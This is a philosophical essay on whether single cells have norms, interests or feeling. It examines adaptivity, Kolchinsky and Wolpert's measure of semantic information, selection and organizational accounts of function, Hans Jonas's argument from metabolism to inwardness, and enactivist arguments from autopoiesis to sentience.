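In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that a boundary between survival and death does not by itself make some conditions better than others for an organism. A system that merely maintains itself either succeeds or fails. It may tolerate a lot of disturbance, but nothing in it distinguishes being safe from being nearly dead. He therefore added adaptivity, the ability to register, at least in some circumstances, whether the system is moving towards or away from the boundary, and to slow or reverse any movement towards it.

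Imagine two cells that each start with 10 units of energy, take in 1.5 units an hour and use 2. One stays where it is and dies after 20 hours. The other registers the decline and, after 10 hours, uses 1 of its remaining 5 units to move to a place where it takes in 2.5 units an hour. Twelve hours later it is back to 10. The poorer place was equally bad for both cells, but only the second registered this and responded. Enactivists build their account of sense-making on this difference. Judged by whether a cell registers its own decline and responds to it, energy taxis comes closer to adaptivity than the chemotaxis that Adler studied.

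### The same sum for a robot

A robot can take the cell's place in this example. Its battery holds 10 units of energy, its motors and circuits use 2 an hour, and it has a solar panel. On a full battery, it runs for 5 hours in the dark and 20 hours in weak light that provides 1.5 units an hour. In stronger light that provides 2.5, its battery gains charge. An engineer can also make it measure its charge and drive towards brighter light when the charge falls. Ashby built a similar machine, the "homeostat", in the 1940s. When certain variables went outside their limits, it switched its own wiring at random until they were stable again.

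So neither the boundary nor simple self-regulation separates the cell from the robot. A projectionist will say we should expect this, because in both cases somebody chose a variable and drew a boundary.

But the robot's boundary is only a limit on its operation, while the cell's existence depends on staying within its boundary. When the robot's charge reaches zero, it stops, but its wheels, case and circuits stay much as they were, and it will start again if someone puts it in the sun a month later. When the imaginary cell runs out of energy, it can no longer repair its membrane or replace its enzymes, so its body starts to break down.

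On the organizational account, the norm is the cell's own because the cell's activity produces the parts that carry out that activity. The robot's activity only uses up charge and wears out parts made in a factory. A robot that built and replaced all its components from raw materials, and fell apart if it stopped, would have norms of its own on this account, whatever it was made of and whoever made the first one. On the selection account, the origin of the robot's design would matter more, although defenders of that account disagree about how far functions can come from a designer's intentions.

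The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard argued that diabetes is only an excess of something normal, since everyone has sugar in the blood and it appears in the urine once it passes a threshold. Canguilhem replied that a laboratory measurement has no value, good or bad, unless the laboratory is connected to a clinic, where people are ill. Similarly, 3 units of energy is a low level only because of what happens to the cell at zero, and the number alone does not show whether zero is the end of the cell or a pause.

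### Scrambling what the cell has to go on

Kolchinsky and Wolpert approached the question through information. A cell's state is correlated with its surroundings in many ways, most of which probably make no difference to the cell. They wanted to identify the correlations that do make a difference only from how the system and its surroundings behave, without assigning the system a goal such as profit or accurate prediction.

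Their method is to break the correlations between a system and its surroundings and see how well the system then survives. If many birds that had hidden food in a forest were each moved to a random part of it, their memories would no longer match the hiding places. More of them would die over the following year, which would show that the information was valuable to them. Rocks swapped between fields would crumble no more in a year than if they had been left in place. A hurricane is more like an organism, because it needs a constant flow of energy from warm sea to cold air. But if it were moved to another stretch of warm sea under cold air, it would be in much the same condition an hour later. The value of the information is therefore close to zero for both rocks and hurricanes.

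To make this exact, they need a measure of how well a system is surviving. They use negative entropy. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread over a system's possible states, and it rises as the system falls into disorder. For a system with states *x*,

$$V = \sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x), \qquad \Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}.$$

They choose entropy partly because living states are rare. They cite an estimate that about one in 2<sup>46,000,000</sup> arrangements of the atoms of an *E. coli* cell is a living *E. coli*. A system that spreads out over its possible states is therefore almost certain to leave the living ones. Δ*V* can also be negative, for example in a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

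A partial scrambling then shows which bits of information matter. In one of their models, food is in one of five places in a row, with equal probability. An agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can eat anything within one place of where it stands. If the food is in any of the three middle places, it can eat at once, and it does not matter which of the three it is. The agent needs to distinguish only far left, near and far right, which have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. That takes

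$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{5}\log_2 5 + \tfrac{3}{5}\log_2 \tfrac{5}{3} \approx 1.37 \text{ bits.}$$

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call these 1.37 bits "semantic information" because the agent's survival depends on them. The rest of the agent's information, about 40% of the total, doesn't affect its survival. Scrambling all of the information lowers the agent's viability by about 22.1 bits.

A bird's memory, like this agent's, is information the system has at the start, whereas a swimming bacterium mostly collects information as it goes. For a system like the bacterium, they leave the starting conditions alone and scramble the information flowing in from its surroundings at each step. For *E. coli*, this would mean letting the cell run and tumble as usual while cutting the connection between its tumbles and the concentration of food.

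The method makes precise the claim that a system uses information to stay in existence, but it does not show that the standard belongs to the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend their choice by arguing that it applies to any physical system and that nearly any other goal requires a system to exist. They also think it may be possible to derive the function objectively. The scientist also chooses the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and how long to wait before measuring.

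A robot that knows where the sunlight is stays charged for longer. This knowledge is worth a lot if the scientist measures the probability that the robot is still running, but little if the scientist measures entropy, because a robot with a dead battery does not decompose and its entropy hardly rises. Entropy also doesn't reflect identity. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a human turning into a rhinoceros would not count as a loss by this measure.

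The method also measures only the value of information, not everything that is good for a system. The hurricane cannot last without warm water, but it scores close to zero because scrambling leaves it in warm water. The method would likewise fail to detect the value of a food that reaches a cell wherever it goes, however much the cell needed it.

### A flame, a spore and a cell that bursts

Few people would say that things can go well or badly for a candle flame, even though it keeps itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the rising hot gas draws in fresh air. A flame on a 10-centimetre candle that burns down 2 centimetres an hour has 5 hours left, by the same calculation used for the starving cell.

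The selection account easily excludes a candle flame, since flames have no inherited traits for selection to work on. The organizational account has to rely on differentiation to exclude it: a flame does not build distinct parts with distinct jobs, and it doesn't make the wick or the wax. This seems a reasonable place to draw a line, but it somewhat weakens the claim that self-maintenance creates norms, since the flame also maintains itself. Justin Garson has objected more generally that closure applies to many simple systems that do not seem to be alive. An adaptivity requirement would also exclude the flame, which does nothing to prolong its burning as the wax runs out. The flame would also score low on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, for the same reason as the hurricane.

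Dormant spores cause the opposite problem. When food runs out, some bacteria, though not *E. coli*, form tough spores that can survive for years with hardly any detectable metabolism. If the imaginary cell cut its energy use to a ten-thousandth, or 0.0002 units an hour, its 10 units would last 50,000 hours, or more than five and a half years. It would produce almost none of its own parts in that time and would persist, much as a rock does, mostly because its coat is tough.

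Boiling a spore for long enough still seems bad for it, and nutrients, which can trigger it to germinate, still seem good for it. The selection account can explain this by treating the coat as an adaptation for surviving hard times. The organizational account has to cover more than the present moment and treat the spore as a stage in a life that maintains itself overall. That is plausible, but it makes the account less independent of history, since the spore differs from a rock partly in where it came from and partly in what it may become. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure depends on the time period chosen. Over a week, a spore does about as well in one patch of soil as in another, so it gets the same kind of score as a rock. Over a period long enough for spores to germinate, the ability to detect nutrients could make a large difference.

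The *P. aeruginosa* cell that bursts to release its toxins is the hardest of these cases. It crosses the viability boundary by its own action, and nothing could be worse for the cell if survival is the standard.

Natural selection can favour it all the same. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

$$rb > c,$$

where *c* is what the helper loses in offspring, *b* is what the relatives gain and *r* is how closely they are related. In a colony of clones *r* is 1. A cell that gives up one cell's worth of descendants and saves three cells' worth among its clones comes out well ahead. If selection shaped bursting in this way, then bursting is what the machinery is for, and a cell that failed to burst at the right moment would be malfunctioning, to its own advantage.

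What helps an organism function usually also helps it stay alive, but a cell that bursts performs its function by dying. A defender of the selection account can say that the signal that triggers bursting helps the cell do what it evolved to do, but it would be strange to add that the signal is good for the cell. It is more natural to say that the cell has a function that benefits others. This supports the earlier suspicion that facts about selection are different from facts about the organism's own good.

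Bursting is a problem for the organizational account because it destroys the organization that produced it. Traits that serve reproduction raise a related problem. An animal's sperm, for example, do nothing to keep it alive. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) respond by treating parent and offspring as continuing the same organization, which such traits then help to maintain. Critics have replied that any plausible solution of this kind turns the organizational account into a version of the etiological one. The solution also doesn't cover the bursting cell, which leaves no offspring and instead helps its relatives.

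One solution is to treat the whole colony as the system. Bursting would then be like the death of cells in a developing hand, which benefits the organism and raises no puzzle. But a colony is much more loosely organized than a body, since its cells can usually live apart and each has a closed organization of its own. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, the information that leads a cell to burst has negative value if the system is the cell, but may well have positive value if the system is the colony. They suggest choosing the boundary that gives the most semantic information, but nobody has done this calculation for a colony fighting rivals.

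In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini instead explain functions as contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival, growth and reproduction. A longer list of goals makes it easier to account for bursting, particularly if it includes helping relatives. It also gives the projectionist room to object, because someone has to say what belongs on the list and what happens when the goals conflict.

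The projection account applies most easily to all three cases. One can take the point of view of the cell, the colony or the lineage, and each gives a clear answer. But the account can't explain why the flame seems so different from the spore if we are only choosing a standard in both cases. The organizational account explains this better, and it also handles the copied cell and the flat robot best. It is the most promising account of what is good for an individual cell, while the selection account better explains traits that harm the cell that has them, such as bursting.

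### Norms without feeling

None of these accounts mentions or implies feeling. Kidneys have functions on the selection account, but nobody supposes that a kidney feels anything. Selection might favour feeling where it exists, but one would have to establish that a cell feels before asking what its feelings are for. An oak tree meets the conditions of the organizational account, but most people who accept that drought is bad for oaks do not think this settles whether oaks suffer. Adaptivity requires the cell to register that it is getting closer to death, but a change in the concentration of some molecule could be enough for that. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure uses probabilities of physical states, so it would give the same result for a cell that felt and one that did not.

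On the projection account, the standard for what is good or bad for a cell comes from the observer's mind. This removes one possible reason for thinking that cells feel, since a cell cannot be aware of a standard that people bring to it. But the account does not show that cells feel nothing, because a cell could feel something even if every statement about what is good for it were only a human way of speaking.

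## Jonas's argument from metabolism to concern

Hans Jonas argued that a cell's constant need for new matter gives it an interest in its own survival, as well as a standard of better and worse. He thought this interest brings with it at least a trace of inner life.

Jonas had studied under the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. He sketched much of the argument while serving as a soldier in the Second World War, in letters to his wife published in English as *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*. He then wrote a systematic book, *Organism and Freedom*, but publishers rejected it, as Hverven and Netland (2021) recount in *Projection or encounter?* He reworked parts of it into the essays of *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), returned to the subject in "Biological Foundations of Individuality" (1968), and was still defending the main ideas in 1991.

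Jonas did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism keeps its form while the matter it consists of comes and goes.
2. It is therefore free of any particular matter, but it needs new matter in order to exist.
3. Its existence is its own continuing achievement, and it can fail.
4. So it has an interest in its own being.
5. So it has some degree of inwardness, an inner side that does not show from outside.

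Biologists can check the claims about form and matter. Jonas starts to interpret when he calls the organism's existence an achievement, and his claims about interest and inwardness go well beyond what biologists could observe.

### Needful freedom

In the 1991 lecture, which appeared in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade* (Jonas, 2009), Jonas starts with ordinary physical things. A proton or a stone lasts just by being there. A stone is the same stone as yesterday if it still consists of the same particles. An organism fails this test, since it constantly takes in new matter and gets rid of old. If a biologist examined an organism twice, a long time apart, and found exactly the same parts, she would conclude that it had died soon after the first examination.

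This is broadly right, with exceptions. Dheur and Saupe (2018) note in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas* that Jonas exempted DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals. Bacteria are also awkward examples of a lasting individual, because a growing bacterium uses much of its new matter to get bigger and then divides in two. After ten divisions there are 1,024 cells, each containing on average less than a thousandth of the first cell's matter, and it is hard to say which, if any, is the original bacterium. But Jonas's argument depends mainly on the point that an active cell cannot keep going on the matter it already has, which is true of bacteria.

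Jonas uses "freedom" to mean that an organism's form does not depend on any particular matter. A bacterium has this freedom even though it cannot choose whether to metabolize. *Hans Jonas' Philosophy of the Organism* quotes a wartime letter in which Jonas calls freedom, "in this descriptive sense", a basic character of life. Metabolism also makes the organism dependent. An atom would still exist if everything around it disappeared, whereas a bacterium would soon run out of fuel. Jonas calls this combination of independence and dependence "needful freedom".

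Jonas thought that needful freedom comes in degrees. In a review of *The Phenomenon of Life*, Di Paolo explains that for Jonas, movement and perception let an animal deal with the distance to its food, and emotion helps it deal with the time before it gets there. Jonas attributed these abilities only to animals. A swimming *E. coli* also crosses a distance to reach food, so it does not fit neatly with plants in his division between plants and animals.

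Jonas knew that much of this is also true of a candle flame. In *Organism and Freedom* he wrote that an organism shares its continuity of form with waves and flames, and that an "internal identity" behind the form makes it an individual. But an observer cannot see this identity as she can see a membrane, so Jonas is already interpreting when he distinguishes the cell from the flame.

### From achievement to interest

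Jonas says in the lecture that organisms exist only by doing something. If a cell stops metabolizing, it soon ceases to exist. Metabolism also requires suitable surroundings, which the cell doesn't control, so from the start the cell is in danger of ceasing to exist. He denied that goal-seeking machines have purposes of their own, partly because pursuing their goals does not keep them in existence.

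Dormant spores are a problem here too, but Jonas could reply, as defenders of the organizational account can, that a spore is one stage in a longer life. The word "achievement" is harder to defend, because people normally use it for something that someone was trying to bring about. A flame's heat keeps it burning, but few people would call the next second of burning the flame's achievement. Calling a cell's survival an achievement assumes that the cell is trying to survive, or at least that survival is its goal.

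Jonas then argues that the possibility of not existing changes what it is to exist. In his view, a stone just exists, but an organism has to affirm its existence against the possibility of not existing, and this makes its existence something it has an interest in. He adds that an organism can cling to its existence only because it can lose it.

"Affirms", "clings" and "says yes" all describe something that already cares what happens to it. Without these words, Jonas has established only that the cell will break down unless it keeps taking in matter, and that it does keep taking in matter. To conclude that the cell has an interest, Jonas also needs the premise that whatever keeps itself in existence when it could cease to exist has an interest in existing. This premise is close to the conclusion, and someone who doubts that bacteria have interests will doubt it for the same reason, though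 many people find it natural for living things. Di Paolo tries to fill this gap by requiring adaptivity.

In *The Phenomenon of Life*, Jonas also claims that past causes are not enough to explain an organism, because its activity is directed at its future existence. But when *E. coli* swims, the change in how its motors turn depends on the chemical concentrations of the past four seconds, and nothing in the mechanism refers to the future. Jonas could reply that this explains how the cell swims but not what the swimming is for. The selection account answers that question by referring to the cell's ancestors, without assuming that the cell has an interest in anything.

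Even if cells have interests, it is not obvious that survival is one of them. Some *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells die by bursting and releasing toxins, apparently to the benefit of their relatives. Hverven and Netland note that Jonas leaves out the relations between parents and offspring, so he has little to say about such cases. In *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology*, Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020) argue that Jonas sees life more as going beyond oneself than as preserving oneself. This reading fits the bursting cells better, but it also weakens Jonas's argument, which derives a cell's interest from the danger of ceasing to exist.

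### What a mathematician God would miss

Jonas defends the idea of an internal identity in "Is God a Mathematician?", one of the essays in *The Phenomenon of Life*. He asks the reader to imagine a God who created the world as nothing but matter extended in space, and who knows it only as such. This God has a complete mathematical description of every particle.

Where a bacterium is swimming, the God would find particles entering a small region, combining with others for a while and leaving. At most it would notice a pattern that persists, like a wave, as particles pass through. Jonas thinks it would have no reason to treat the pattern as a single thing that keeps itself going, and would miss what he calls the point of life, "its being self-centered individuality".

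Jonas thinks human beings do not miss this because they are organisms themselves. His principle is that "life can be known only by life". The God could describe how light enters an eye and what happens in the nerves behind it, but it would not know sight as an experience. Jonas concludes that the mathematical description is an abstraction from the real world and that there is no such God.

But the God would know more about the bacterium than Jonas suggests. From the movements of the particles, it could work out how the cell's parts sustain one another and how much longer the cell will last with sugar than without it. So it could discover all the facts on which the organizational account bases the cell's norms. Anything it still missed would have to be something beyond those facts, such as concern or feeling.

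People know that a physical description of sight leaves something out because they can see. Whether such a description also leaves something out for a bacterium is the point in dispute. If bacteria have no inner life, the God misses nothing by failing to find one. The thought experiment gives good reason to think that a physical description can leave out experience where it exists, but it can't show which things have experience.

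The principle that only life can know life has a similar weakness. Someone can know what striving is without knowing which things strive, although a being without needs or a body plausibly could not fully grasp what striving is. A person may need to have felt pain to fully understand the word "pain", but their own toothache is not evidence that oysters feel pain.

### Science, purpose and evolution

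Jonas also argues more generally for purpose in nature. He points out that scientists adopted a rule against explaining things by purposes, which he calls "a methodological principle guiding inquiry", and never discovered that nature has none. In *Evoluce a svoboda*, the Czech translation of a later essay, he similarly says that biologists have to ignore inner life because their rules confine them to external, physical facts.

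If so, the absence of purposes from biological explanations is weak evidence that bacteria have none. But sceptics can fairly reply that these explanations work very well without purposes, and ask why anyone should add them.

Jonas answers that nobody can consistently deny purpose altogether. A philosopher who argues that there are no purposes is trying to convince her readers, which is itself acting for a purpose, so her act contradicts her claim. This argument works against someone who thinks that nobody ever acts for a purpose, but not against someone who thinks that people have purposes and that these consist of physical processes in their brains. Hverven and Netland, who are sympathetic to Jonas, agree that the argument on its own establishes purpose only in human beings.

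Jonas uses evolution to extend his argument from human beings to other organisms. Descartes treated the human mind as separate from the rest of nature. Jonas thought the theory of evolution "undid Descartes' work more effectively than any metaphysical critique", because it showed that people and all other organisms are related. Since people have purposes and inner lives, anyone who claims that these appeared in human beings without precursors now has to explain how.

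This is a strong argument against the view that only humans have minds, but a much weaker one about bacteria, because evolution regularly produces traits that distant ancestors did not have at all. Birds, for example, descend through a long series of small changes from single cells that could not fly. Feeling may have begun just as gradually in early animals with nervous systems.

The argument from continuity also applies before the first cell, because cells presumably came from non-living chemistry by small steps. If feeling could not have begun at any point in a gradual process, then the chemicals must have had it too, which is close to what Haeckel believed. Jonas wanted inwardness to begin with life. In the letters of 1944 he traced the possibility of life and sensation back to matter itself, but he also called the appearance of life an "ontological revolution", meaning that a new kind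 of being appeared. Since he accepts that something new began with life, he cannot use continuity to rule out the possibility that feeling began later.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

In 2016 Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward accused Jonas of anthropomorphism. They read him as projecting the purposes people experience in themselves onto cells, against the evidence of science. In a passage that Hverven and Netland quote, Villalobos and Ward say Jonas believes that when science and anthropomorphism conflict, "what is wrong is modern science, not anthropomorphism". The charge also affects enactivists, because Weber and Varela drew on Jonas's account of metabolism in *Life after Kant* (2002).

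Some of Jonas's wording suggests this reading. He says that "the observer of life must be prepared by life", and that we understand metabolism as an act only through the "interpolation of an internal identity". The French philosopher Renaud Barbaras had already objected that nothing an observer finds in the external process justifies this interpolation.

Hverven and Netland reply that Jonas opposed the idea that science gives a complete account of nature, not science itself. One can reject that idea and still accept everything biologists have found out about cells. Hverven and Netland also point out that Jonas himself warned against anthropomorphism and said that people must use the evidence of their own experience critically. This answers the complaint that he is unscientific, but leaves open whether he had good grounds for ascribing purposes to cells.

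Their more interesting reply is that Jonas did not think people start from their own minds and then project. In his 1969 essay "Change and Permanence", he argues that people come to know their own minds only through knowing others, and that animals recognise aggression in another creature's eyes or posture, even across species. *Organism and Freedom* gives everyday examples. To find out whether an accident victim is alive, people check for breathing and a heartbeat. They may tickle a motionless lizard with a stalk of grass to see whether it moves, or watch a newly planted sapling for several days to see whether it grows. Hverven and Netland think Jonas's view rests on such encounters. On their reading, people first meet other organisms as beings that act, and only later learn to think of them as matter.

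This is a better account of how people recognise life than the one Barbaras attacks. But the grass stalk test only shows whether the lizard is alive, and everyone already agrees that bacteria are alive. Impressions of purpose can also be wrong, as Hverven and Netland accept, and they are especially unreliable under a microscope. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jittering in water and at first suspected that the movement was a sign of life, but he then found that powdered minerals moved in the same way.

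Jonas's text is not consistent on this point either. A few pages after the lizard example, he says that people observe only the lizard's movements and know about sensing and excitement "from within", from their own case, which is much closer to the inference his critics describe.

Another defense of Jonas does not depend on encounters. In most of his analysis, Jonas starts from metabolism and asks what it requires, without mentioning human experience. He brings in experience later, as the source of the idea of an internal identity. He seems to think this idea is indispensable. Without it, he says, metabolism is a "meaningless" persistence of shape, and no one can understand it as an organism renewing itself. If he is right, a critic who calls the cell's identity a projection undermines her own understanding of what a metabolizing cell is. Thompson later developed a transcendental argument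 along these lines, which concerns what people must presuppose to understand something at all.

But we probably don't have to presuppose this much. The organizational account can use the loop that a cell's parts form to explain both how the cell renews itself and what makes it one individual, without positing a self behind the loop. Jonas would say that this describes only the form, but he never explains what the internal identity consists of in the cell, so it is hard to see what adding it explains.

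Even if people could not understand cells in any other way, that might be a fact only about how people think, as in Kant's account of natural purposes. Pommier (2017), in *Hans Jonas's Biological Philosophy*, similarly asks whether Jonas is describing how life appears to people or making a metaphysical claim about what life is. The indispensability defence supports the descriptive reading better than the metaphysical one, but Jonas needs the metaphysical one if sugar is to matter to the bacterium even when no one is thinking about it.

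Jonas suggests that human beings are the most complete kind of being we know, and that we can understand other beings by subtracting from the human case. Hverven and Netland object that this leaves no room for abilities humans lack. An eagle's flight, for example, is treated as just another way of moving around. For a bacterium, we would have to subtract nearly everything, including the brain, the emotions and the senses as people know them. Jonas says that something remains, but his method gives almost no idea of what it is.

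### Whether interest means feeling

Jonas took the idea of concern from Heidegger, who used the word *Sorge* for the way people are involved in their own lives, mostly without thinking about it. Heidegger applied it only to human beings, but Jonas extended it to all organisms. Since concern in this sense need not be conscious, a cell could perhaps be concerned with its own existence without feeling anything. Grelz (2026), in *Life at the margins of matter*, counts Jonas as an advocate of "asubjective teleology", or purpose without a subject.

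Much of what Jonas wrote is hard to reconcile with that. In one of the 1944 letters, he describes an infusorium, an old name for a microscopic aquatic creature, bumping into another body. He says the contact affects it "in terms of sensation" as well as mechanically, and that it "feels itself in the stimulus". In *The Phenomenon of Life*, he writes that evolution lets us extend "feeling, striving, suffering" and enjoyment from human beings to all living things, and that "there is no teleology without inwardness". By inwardness he usually seems to mean feeling, though very faint in the simplest organisms.

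Jonas is more cautious in his 1991 lecture, where he says that nobody can know where in evolution inwardness first appeared. He is inclined to suspect that it began, very faintly, with the first cells, but he claims only that it had appeared by the time animals could perceive and move. He also says that nothing can be worthwhile except to a being that feels, and calls the capacity to feel the mother of all values.

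These two claims do not fit well with the argument from metabolism. If an interest requires feeling, then Jonas has to show that cells feel before he can say that they have interests, and he admits that he only suspects they feel. If an interest does not require feeling, then a cell can have one because of its metabolism alone, but that interest is no longer a reason to think that the cell feels.

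In *Organism and Freedom*, Jonas gives an argument connecting metabolism to concern. To keep itself going, an organism has to take in some things and avoid others. It can only do this if its surroundings affect it, and so, Jonas writes, "only by being sensitive can life be active". He adds that sensing alone would not make anything move. When someone pokes a lizard and it runs away, he argues, some drive or self-concern in the lizard must turn the sensation into movement.

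A cell could not select anything if nothing affected it, but *E. coli*'s receptors meet this requirement, and biologists can explain how they influence its motors without mentioning a drive. To reach inwardness, Jonas needs sensitivity to be something the cell feels. He moves easily from sensitivity to feeling because he treats "feeling" and "irritability and reactivity to stimulus" as different names for the same thing. The older use of "sentient" has the same ambiguity.

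Jonas saw that behaviour alone does not settle the matter. In the lecture he says that, by the usual standards of natural science, a mechanism without consciousness could do everything a conscious brain does and would have served natural selection just as well. He thought it absurd to conclude that consciousness does nothing, so he trusted people's own experience that what they feel affects what they do. That is reasonable for humans. But bacteria cannot report any such experience, so Jonas has only their selective behaviour to go on, which he admits a mechanism without feeling could produce.

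## The enactive argument from self-production to feeling

Jonas described metabolism in words such as "achievement" and "interest", so critics could reply that he had put the concern into the cell himself. Weber and Varela thought he lacked only a scientific theory of how an organism produces itself. They thought biology had since provided one, the theory of autopoiesis, which Maturana and Varela developed in Santiago, Chile, in the early 1970s. Enactivists use it to argue that a bacterium makes sense of its surroundings, and one can extend the argument to conclude that the bacterium feels. But when Maturana and Varela first presented the theory, they used it to argue that organisms have no purposes.

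### Self-production without purpose

"Autopoiesis" means self-production. Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces its own components. These components keep regenerating the network and set it apart from its surroundings as a single thing. In a bacterium, for example, the enzymes and membrane maintain each other, and the membrane marks where the cell ends.

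Maturana and Varela call organisms machines, meaning that ordinary physical processes explain them and that they are defined by how their parts are related, whatever the parts consist of. A cell makes and keeps replacing its own parts, unlike a car, whose parts come from a factory, or a crystal, whose arrangement is static. It also keeps its own organization constant, whereas a thermostat keeps a temperature roughly constant.

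Maturana and Varela deny that a cell has a purpose, because they think purposes belong to an observer's description. Someone who has watched a bacterium reach some sugar can consider the start and end of its journey together, and so say that it swam in order to get there. But each run and tumble came from the state of the cell and its surroundings at the time. In their view, talk of purpose can help a listener picture how a machine works, but it does not explain what the machine does. They conclude that "living systems, as physical autopoietic machines, are purposeless systems". They are about as doubtful about their own purposes, writing that some organisms, themselves included, "may even appear capable" of setting a purpose in advance.

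They did think that all organisms are cognitive. Maturana argued in 1970 that a cell's circular organization implies a kind of prediction, since the cell will disintegrate unless the kinds of interaction that sustained it recur. By "cognition" he meant an organism's acting in ways relevant to maintaining itself. A bacterium that takes in sugar is cognitive in this sense, but as Thompson points out, the original writings on autopoiesis do not mention sentience.

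### Weber and Varela's reversal

In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela argue that organisms have real purposes. A cell has to keep producing itself, and they call this activity a "self-affirmation" whose basic purpose is to maintain the cell's identity. Events outside the cell are therefore good or bad for it depending on how they affect this activity. Weber and Varela distinguish the cell's environment, the physical influences that reach it, from its world, which is what those influences signify for its continued existence. Sucrose in the water is part of the environment of both a pebble and a bacterium, but it is food only in the world of a bacterium that swims towards it and uses it to stay alive.

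The enactive account correctly allows that a cell may approach something that is not good for it. Adler's mutants swam towards galactose but could not use it, so on this account the sugar was not food for them.

Weber and Varela define autopoiesis in almost the same way as Maturana and Varela had, and they report no new experiments. They treat purpose as a fact about the cell, whereas Maturana and Varela had treated it as an observer's shorthand. They accept that one can describe the loop of metabolism and membrane entirely from the outside, as most biochemists do, but they think the cell's self-production also creates a point of view. Their main reason, which comes from Jonas, is that people know from their own lives what it is to strive to go on existing, and can recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a repellent.

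Some still defend Maturana's side of this disagreement. *Living systems* compares the two approaches and begins with the worry that words such as "purpose" and "valuation" are usually out of place in descriptions of nature. If so, anyone who applies them to cells needs to explain what makes cells different. Autopoiesis does distinguish a cell from a pebble, but Maturana and Varela already knew this when they denied that cells have purposes.

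Weber and Varela also write that an individual that produces itself is "ipso facto a locus of sensation and agency". "Ipso facto" means "by that very fact", but the fact here is only that the cell produces itself. Their definition of subjectivity, an organism's absolute interest in its continued existence, does not include sensation either.

Human beings may be a poor guide to whether cells feel. Weber and Varela say that a multicellular organism does not construct itself in the way a single cell does, and that it is autonomous through its nervous system. If they are right, the beings we know to have feelings are autonomous in a different way from bacteria, and their feelings may depend on that difference.

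### Why survival has to come in degrees

Di Paolo objects that mere self-maintenance either succeeds or fails, and his objection applies directly to the values that Weber and Varela ascribed to the cell. By that standard, a starving cell that is still intact is doing as well as a well-fed one. *Enactivism, action and normativity* (Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, 2015) quotes his explanation: "Events that provoke the same regulative response are not meaningfully distinguishable."

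Tiny chemical sacs called vesicles show the problem. Thompson, in *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011), describes vesicles that produce their own membranes and can repair them when they break. They are minimally autopoietic, but they have no metabolism and do not adjust their behaviour to their surroundings. Maturana and Varela thought that every autopoietic physical system was alive, which would include these vesicles. Many enactivists now say that life also requires what Di Paolo called adaptivity, the capacity to register and respond to one's own decline. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, agree with earlier critics that the original theory was too abstract and said too little about how organisms adapt to their surroundings.

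Thompson uses chemotaxis as his example of adaptivity, but *E. coli*'s receptors respond to a chemical whether or not the cell can use it. Energy taxis therefore fits Di Paolo's definition better. Enactivists could still say that some bacterial behaviour is adaptive, but they shouldn't assume that all seeking and avoiding is.

### Thompson's five steps

Enactivists call a system "autonomous" if its processes depend on one another in a loop and would run down without that loop. They call the second condition precariousness. When a cell breaks open, for example, its contents drift apart and its metabolism stops. Thompson gives the similar example of an ant that eventually dies when separated from its colony.

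He says sense-making has three parts: openness to the surroundings, finding things in them good or bad, and taking a direction in response. In a bacterium, the receptors would provide the openness, sugar would count as good, and the cell would respond with longer runs towards it.

Thompson then constructs an argument from autonomy to sentience in order to test it. Put a little more simply, it goes like this:

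1. Any autonomous system that is also adaptive makes sense of its surroundings, because it responds differently to events that are good and bad for it.
2. A cell that produces itself and is adaptive is a living individual, and is the simplest molecular example of such a system.
3. Sense-making implies motivation and affect. The system feels attracted or repelled, and things have a positive or negative valence for it.
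4. So a system needs motivation and affect to make sense of anything.
5. So any adaptive system that produces itself has motivation and affect, and is therefore sentient.

The fourth step mostly repeats the third, so the main line of the argument is

$$\text{adaptive autonomy} \Rightarrow \text{sense-making} \Rightarrow \text{motivation and affect} \Rightarrow \text{sentience}.$$

If the premises are true, bacteria are sentient. Thompson accepts the first two as working principles of the enactive approach and has the most trouble with the third. Other philosophers would reject the first premise.

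### Whether a cell has norms

In a 2017 paper, Nathaniel Barrett examined the "normative turn" in enactive theory, the move towards saying that organisms have values and norms of their own. Thompson agrees that this move raises important and complicated questions but leaves them aside, so his argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that a cell has norms.

Heras-Escribano and colleagues reject the enactivist claim that a bacterium can set a norm for itself and follow it. Their argument draws on Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. Wittgenstein pointed out that someone trying to follow a rule can get it wrong, so following a rule must be different from merely thinking that one is following it. If a person invents a rule that nobody else could check, whatever seems right to her will count as right, so there is no real difference between getting it right and getting it wrong.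 Heras-Escribano and colleagues conclude that norms are essentially social.

Enactivists have a good reply to part of this. They say the norm is to stay viable, and a cell can fail to do that whatever it does and however things seem to it, if they seem any way at all. The cell can therefore make mistakes, which would be impossible if the norm were just whatever it does. A cell that exhausts its energy moving toward a sugar it cannot use is doing badly by this standard, even with nobody else there to correct it.

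The other part of the objection is harder to answer. Heras-Escribano and colleagues deny that calling something right or wrong describes a fact. Even if a cell will die in five hours without sugar, on their view that fact alone cannot make it wrong for the cell to swim away from the sugar. *Naturalism, non-factualism, and normative situated behaviour* (Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García, 2018) develops the point and argues that enactivists and the reductionists they oppose both mistakenly assume that such judgments describe facts. The projection account also denies that facts about a cell can give it a standard of its own.

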